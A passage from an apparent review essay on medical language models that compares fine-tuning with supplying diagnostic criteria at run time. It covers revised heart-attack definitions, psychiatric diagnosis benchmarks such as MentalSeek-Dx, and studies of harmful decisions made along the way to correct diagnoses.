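Training is a large one-time cost, while supplying the criteria at run time adds to the cost of every case. Cao and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-5.4, 10,000 cases cost $409 with GuideSkill and $201 when the model is asked to reason step by step. Extracting the findings for all five candidates at once, without extended reasoning, cut GuideSkill's cost to $112 and reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points. But this version treats any finding the model doesn't extract as absent, which is risky when records are incomplete. liteOdyssey needed no training and its files take up only 46 MB, but its 42 rounds on 50 cases amount to about 2,100 diagnostic runs, plus the clinicians' time.

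Written procedures and rules are much easier to inspect than parameters. A clinician can read the sarcoidosis function, find the condition about other causes and correct it. In GuideSkill, this kind of review showed that one unusual case had turned a correct rule into a bad one. If a fine-tuned model had learned the same mistake, it would probably show up only as wrong answers. But clinicians can't inspect the whole process this way, because a language model still extracts the findings in GuideSkill and writes the final answer in VerClin. Either step can go wrong even when the rules are correct.

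Privacy depends more on where the model runs than on which method is used. Fine-tuning an open model can keep notes inside the hospital, but the model may memorise parts of them, which makes it harder to share. A rule library is easier to check for patient details before release. Run-time systems built on commercial models have to send each case to the provider. Cao and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both used institutionally approved Microsoft Azure services for restricted patient data, and Cao and colleagues ran their open models locally. Tools can also leak patient information. For example, liteOdyssey sends searches to outside services such as PubMed, and a list of rare features might identify a patient even without a name.

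### Replacing a revised criterion

Supplying the criteria at run time should have its clearest advantage over fine-tuning when a criterion changes. If the A1C threshold rose to 7.5%, a developer could change one number in a function, and every later calculation would use it. A fine-tuned model would need new training examples and might still use the old threshold.

Changing the text in a prompt is less reliable than changing code. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 real guideline revisions. Each model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then had to write the updated recommendation.

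| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

When new advice replaced old advice, Qwen3-4B identified 94.5% of the changes but fully applied only 41.1%. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase how often it fully applied the changes. Some of the omissions were harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers and found that 61 of the 144 incomplete ones were clinically wrong. Language models did most of the other grading. The test prompt included the old recommendation. A hospital could leave it out of the prompt, but couldn't remove what the model had learned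 of it in training.

### Training a model to use what it is given

Training and supplying the criteria at run time can work together, and a few studies suggest combining them. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) paired 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with invented outdated versions, then tested whether models would accept the current advice and reject the outdated advice. GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice.

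The researchers tried retrieval, DPO and both together on models they could train. Retrieval alone made two small models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral-8B, worse at rejecting outdated advice. This table shows how much the models contradicted themselves on the paired recommendations (lower is better).

| Model | Unchanged | Retrieval | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
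| Ministral-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | lower than unchanged | 0.10 |

The combination also gave the best overall score for every model. DPO may have taught the models to rely on the retrieved text when it conflicted with their memory. Or they may have memorised the answers, since the test used the same fixed set of recommendations as the training. A test on recommendations left out of training would distinguish between these explanations.

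Models with medical training also need good retrieval. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) tested four clinically fine-tuned models. Their average accuracy was 67% with ordinary retrieval and 75% with a method that searched and reasoned in several steps.

The held-out guideline test by Shen and colleagues comes closest to showing that training improves the use of new criteria, because MedGuideX beat its base model when both had the relevant passage. But the test did not cover the harder task of recognising when the evidence is insufficient.

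No study has yet compared the two approaches on that task. A fair experiment would test a base model and its fine-tuned version, each with and without the criteria supplied. All four setups would judge the same notes, some with complete evidence and some with incomplete evidence, on diseases absent from training. If supplying the criteria raised ConfiDx's balanced accuracy well above 0.52, its main problem on new diseases would be recalling the criteria. If the base model did equally well with the same criteria, fine-tuning would have added little.

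## Limits of following criteria in clinical practice

A model can apply diagnostic criteria correctly and still be wrong about the patient. Criteria reduce a disease to findings that doctors can check, but those findings can be absent in patients who have the disease and present in patients who don't. Professional bodies also revise their criteria, and some criteria depend on judgements about which careful doctors may disagree.

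### When the criteria and the diagnosis disagree

To diagnose a heart attack, Thygesen's *Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2018) requires a rising or falling level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, with at least one result above the normal limit. It also requires a sign that the heart is short of blood, such as typical symptoms or new changes on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Troponin takes hours to rise, so a patient who reaches hospital quickly may have a normal first result. The correct conclusion under the criteria is then "not established", but the patient may well be having a heart attack, and some ECG patterns call for treatment before any troponin result comes back. A model that correctly answers "not established" could therefore contribute to harm if a doctor takes the answer to mean "no heart attack".

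Models may also misjudge criteria when symptoms are atypical. Heart attack symptoms are often subtler in women and can include fatigue, nausea and shortness of breath, according to Nautilus' *New Heart Attack Definitions Could Lead to Better Care for Women* (2026). A model that has mostly seen notes about crushing chest pain could mark the symptom criterion as unmet for these patients.

Patients can also meet most of the criteria without having the disease. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Takotsubo cardiomyopathy, a temporary weakening of the heart muscle that often follows severe stress. It can cause chest pain, ECG changes and raised troponin, so doctors may need images of the coronary arteries to tell it from a heart attack.

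Criteria written for research limit how accurately a model that follows them can diagnose patients. Given the error rates of the classification criteria for axial spondyloarthritis, a model that applied them perfectly would have a precision and recall of only about 80%.

Two official definitions of the same disease can also lead to different diagnoses. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, requires re-experiencing the event, avoiding reminders of it and a continuing sense of threat. The American manual, DSM-5, also requires at least two negative changes in mood or beliefs. A patient with flashbacks, avoidance and constant watchfulness but no such changes could therefore have PTSD under ICD-11 but not under DSM-5. A model needs to be told which definition to apply, and its answer should name that definition.

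### The new definition of a heart attack

In late August 2026, four cardiology organisations published the Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction. The 2018 version had five numbered types of heart attack, including type 1, caused by a ruptured or eroded plaque in a coronary artery, and type 2, caused by a mismatch between the heart's oxygen supply and its needs. The new version has three categories: primary, secondary and procedure-related. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026), it also refines the criteria for heart muscle injury, supports separate troponin limits for women and men, and adds objective criteria for silent heart attacks, which patients do not notice.

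ConfiDx's heart attack criteria come from the 2018 definition. The table shows what a model trained on that definition might do now, assuming its training notes used one troponin limit for everyone. For one widely used test, that limit is about 26 ng/L, while the sex-specific limits are about 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men.

| Patient | Answer from the old training | Answer under the new definition |
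|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, clear ECG changes, very high troponin | heart attack, type 1 | heart attack, but without a numbered type |
| Woman with symptoms, troponin rising to 20 ng/L | troponin criterion unmet | met, using the limit for women |
| Man with symptoms, troponin rising to 30 ng/L | troponin criterion met | unmet so far, using the limit for men |
| Signs of an old, unnoticed heart attack | judged by the 2018 evidence | judged by the new criteria for silent heart attacks |

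Most clear cases would keep the same diagnosis. The errors would mainly affect borderline patients, and some would particularly affect women. The 2018 document already recommended separate limits for women and men on high-sensitivity troponin tests, so a model trained on notes that used those limits would avoid the mistakes in the second and third rows.

Renaming the types might not be enough to update a model's answers. In 2018, type 2 heart attacks included those caused by a tear in the wall of a coronary artery and those caused by severe bleeding elsewhere in the body, which deprives the heart of oxygen. A system based on underlying causes could separate these. Nicholas Mills, who chaired the work for the European Society of Cardiology, said doctors had sometimes found the numbered types hard to apply, which led to inconsistent diagnoses. A model trained on those diagnoses would learn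 the inconsistencies.

ConfiDx names the disease without its type, so the revision would mostly affect its other three tasks. The model might list evidence that no longer counts, treat too little evidence as sufficient, or require a finding that is no longer necessary. These errors would not lower its score on the original test, because the test labels come from the same 2018 criteria as the training labels.

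The original data already mixed versions of the criteria. Most of the Boston notes were written before the 2018 definition, so the diagnosis in a note and the criteria used to label its evidence could come from different editions.

According to the American Heart Association's *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, the definition is expected to be updated regularly as new evidence emerges. In the same month, the same four organisations proposed a major update to their definition of heart failure, only five years after the first one (Cassella, 2026, *Cardiologists Just Changed The Universal Definition of Heart Failure*). Each revision requires new labels unless a developer supplies the criteria at run time.

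### Psychiatric criteria and missing evidence

Psychiatric criteria often have a simple structure. For major depressive disorder, DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, along with significant distress or impairment. Counting symptoms is easy, but it is harder to decide whether a patient's mood was low for most of the day, nearly every day, or whether the distress was significant.

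In *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) aimed to make diagnoses more consistent. They note that clinicians can disagree about the same patient, and that one clinician may interpret similar symptoms differently in different patients. They fine-tuned Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 on psychiatrist-patient conversations, each with diagnostic reasoning and a final diagnosis. A fourth model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, then combined the three models' answers.

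The dataset had about 2,000 records, two-thirds for training and a sixth each for validation and testing. That would leave more than 300 test cases, but the paper does not report overall accuracy on them. Its evidence is loss curves for Llama-3 and a few worked examples, which do not support the claim that fine-tuning substantially increased diagnostic accuracy.

The six published example dialogues are also only a few lines long, and none contains enough evidence under DSM-5 for the diagnosis it is labeled with.

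| Reference diagnosis | Evidence in the dialogue | Examples of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | low mood for weeks, no enjoyment, poor sleep, no appetite | a fifth symptom |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | constant worry for over six months, poor concentration, tension | a third associated symptom |
| Panic disorder | sudden breathlessness and racing heart, worry about another attack | at least two more symptoms during an attack |
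| PTSD | an accident, flashbacks, avoidance | changes in mood or beliefs; signs of heightened arousal; duration |
| Bipolar I disorder, manic episode | elevated mood, little sleep, racing thoughts, constant talking, several new projects | duration; severity |
| Schizophrenia | hearing voices, fear that people want to harm the patient | duration; effect on daily life |

The right response to each dialogue would have been to ask more questions. Some answers came close before fine-tuning. Llama-3's answer included the five-symptom requirement and described depression as "a strong contender", while Mistral's described PTSD as a preliminary possibility that needed a full evaluation. After fine-tuning, both models output only a diagnosis and a code. Bandara and colleagues count this as greater precision, but the answers no longer included the criteria or any indication of uncertainty.

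The training data probably encouraged this. One published training record describes some PTSD symptoms as "not fully elaborated" but still gives the diagnosis. The same conversation appears among the examples used to evaluate the models, so they may have been tested on a conversation they had trained on.

For that conversation, the fine-tuned Qwen2 answered "Unknown", while the other two models answered PTSD. The combining model suggested that Qwen2 might require more symptoms, but chose PTSD because the majority agreed and the symptoms seemed to fit. It also stated that DSM-5 requires a subset of symptoms from each category, but did not account for the lack of clear evidence in two categories. The rejected answer, "Unknown", was the closest to the written criteria. When models have all learned from the same kind of labels, agreement between them is a poor substitute for checking the evidence.

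### MentalSeek-Dx

*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that training can improve psychiatric diagnosis. Its benchmark has 712 hospital records covering 76 ICD-11 disorders in 16 categories. Two senior psychiatrists labelled each record independently (Cohen's kappa above 0.8) and settled disagreements in meetings. The models received the record and a list of possible categories and disorders.

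The 18 existing models were much better at identifying the broad category than the exact disorder. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate on disorders, got 80.8% of the categories right but only 59.7% of the disorders. It did well on obsessive-compulsive and related disorders (87.5%) but poorly on mood disorders (40.2%) and on schizophrenia and related disorders (34.4%). Twelve psychiatrists reviewed 360 wrong answers from the models. The most common problems were wrong inferences (25%), identification failures (22%) and omitted symptoms (21%).

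To train MentalSeek-Dx, Sun and colleagues broke diagnosis into three steps. The model first uses the symptoms to choose a category, then lists possible disorders in that category, and finally compares them to choose one. After supervised fine-tuning on these steps, reinforcement learning rewarded each of them:

reward = α₁ × category + α₂ × candidate list + α₃ × final diagnosis

A correct category or final diagnosis scores 1. The candidate list scores 1 if the right disorder comes first, 0.75 if second, 0.5 if third, 0.25 if fourth, and 0 otherwise. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ shift emphasis from the category to the later steps over five rounds of training.

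| Version of the 14-billion-parameter model | Correct disorder |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 29.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning without the three steps | 47.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with the three steps | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning added | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with changing weights | 70.1% |

Teaching the steps added about 17 points, nearly as much as ordinary fine-tuning had. Each of the reinforcement learning changes added about 20 correct cases out of 712. The final model, MentalSeek-Dx, was 10 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference too large to be chance. However, that model dates from September 2025, and newer general models may do better. A fairer comparison would also give the general models the ICD-11 criteria, because MentalSeek-Dx had learned from examples built on a detailed knowledge base of those criteria.

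The training labels are less reliable than the test labels. DeepSeek-R1 used the knowledge base to choose a diagnosis for each of 15,000 hospital cases, then rewrote the case to fit the diagnosis better. On the benchmark, without the knowledge base, DeepSeek-R1 identified only 55.2% of disorders correctly. If it mislabelled a training case, the rewrite could make the evidence match the wrong label. Even when the label was right, the rewrite could remove some of the gaps and contradictions that a model has to learn to notice.

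The benchmark also leaves out difficult cases, because Sun and colleagues excluded patients with more than one disorder, unclear conclusions or incomplete investigations. Every remaining record has exactly one correct answer from the list, so the model never has to say that the criteria are not met. The rewards do not depend on this ability either, since they are based on the category, the candidates and the final diagnosis. Sun and colleagues report no test on disorders kept out of training, so the results do not show whether the three-step method carries over to new disorders. The model also reads only text, while a psychiatrist can observe how a patient speaks and behaves.

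### From numerical scores to psychiatric judgement

The results of Staniek and colleagues on organ-failure scores probably carry over to combining the findings in a psychiatric diagnosis. A model that can learn to add six SOFA scores can probably learn to count depressive symptoms and check whether there are five. A program can do this too. Bandara and colleagues describe an earlier system in which a language model turned DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 criteria into logical rules, and a conventional program applied them to structured patient data. Only the version with rules corrected by experts consistently agreed with the manuals.

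Somebody still has to turn the patient's words into structured data. "I've been feeling really down for weeks" does not establish that the patient felt low nearly every day. A program can label SOFA examples exactly, but it cannot calculate whether distress is significant, so clinicians have to label that. A model trained on their labels will reproduce whatever threshold they used.

In the sepsis forecasts, the intensive-care model applied the rule almost perfectly, but to wrong estimates of the next day's measurements. A psychiatric model could similarly count five symptoms correctly after wrongly accepting two of them. The intensive-care model's success with learned exceptions to the scores is not reassuring, because those exceptions came from a fixed list, while clinical judgement varies.

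A useful psychiatric test would therefore grade the model on each criterion separately, using labels from several clinicians. Researchers could measure the model's accuracy on the criteria where the clinicians agree. Where they disagree, the model should report that the criterion is open to interpretation and point to the patient's relevant words.

### Doctors who gave their diagnosis first

If criteria need judgement, it makes sense for a model to assist a doctor. In the ConfiDx experiment on 200 notes about unseen diseases, doctors gave their diagnosis first and the model responded to it. With its help, they got better at recognising and explaining missing evidence, but their diagnostic accuracy barely changed.

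The doctors' initial diagnoses were correct for 81% of the notes, and the model disagreed with most of the wrong ones. Their accuracy would have reached 95% if they had corrected all of those and ignored the model's mistaken objections, but knowing that a diagnosis may be wrong does not tell a doctor which one is right.

This order of work suits the model's abilities because, given a likely disease, it can focus on the evidence for that disease. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the doctors' diagnosis helped the model retrieve the relevant knowledge. But this approach depends on the doctors being right. The model sometimes agreed with a wrong diagnosis, which could have made the doctors more confident in it.

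The experiment did not test what happens when doctors see the model's diagnosis before making their own, which Zhou and colleagues leave for future work. On its own, the model diagnosed fewer than 30% of the unseen-disease notes correctly, so doctors would usually start from a wrong suggestion. Some would reject it, but others might stop looking for alternatives. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of an AI system in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final clinical record. The ConfiDx experiment also used finished notes and experienced specialists with internet access, so it does not show how the model would affect a junior doctor who must make decisions while results are still arriving.

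### Correct diagnoses reached by unsafe routes

Chen and colleagues examined those earlier decisions directly by replaying 300 cases in stages. At each stage, every AI system was given only the evidence available at that point and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay in hospital. The researchers tested seven systems on cardiology patients from a Chinese hospital, and four of the systems on MIMIC-IV cardiology patients and on ASCENT, a public set of teaching cases.

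Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The annotators knew the patient's final diagnosis but had to judge each decision by the evidence available at the time. The table counts only runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis. "Potentially harmful" means a decision could have caused moderate or severe harm if staff had followed it.

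| Cases | Average stages per case | Potentially harmful decision along the way | Clinically unacceptable decision along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 5.8 | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 2.7 | 39.6% | 24.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese hospital's patients, but 35.2% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. That leaves about 59% of all runs with an acceptable diagnosis and no such decision. Grading only the final diagnosis would not detect these decisions.

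The most common failure at the Chinese hospital was omitting an urgent action (42.0%), followed by settling on a conclusion too early (15.0%). Training on diagnostic criteria might reduce premature conclusions, because it teaches a model to notice missing evidence. It would do less to prevent omitted urgent actions, because a patient with a suspected heart attack may need treatment before the diagnosis is established, and diagnostic criteria do not cover when to start. None of the seven systems had ConfiDx's training, so the audit does not show whether such training makes decisions safer.

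The percentages depend partly on case length, because one harmful decision makes a whole run count as unsafe. If every decision carried a 20% risk, 36% of runs with two decisions would include a harmful one, compared with 67% of runs with five. The MIMIC-IV cases had the most stages, but data restrictions prevented testing the strongest models on them. Chen and colleagues did not rate the decisions of the doctors who treated these patients, so it is unclear whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

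Harm is also difficult to judge. Ten annotators who rated the same 50 errors agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance on whether the potential harm was at least moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.16). A language model used as a judge classified 50.0% of decisions as potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% under the clinical ratings. Automated grading, which many studies of guideline-following rely on, is therefore a weak measure of safety.

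Having a doctor reject bad decisions solves only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues tested different kinds of feedback on 150 runs in which a system had made an error. Telling the system to reconsider fixed the error 24.8% of the time, while explaining the problem, the right action and the reason for that action fixed it 73.6% of the time. But within the next two stages, a new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem appeared in 30.2% of the runs with a full explanation, compared with 19.7% of those with a simple rejection. One possible reason is that the systems kept relying on the correction after new results had made it out of date.
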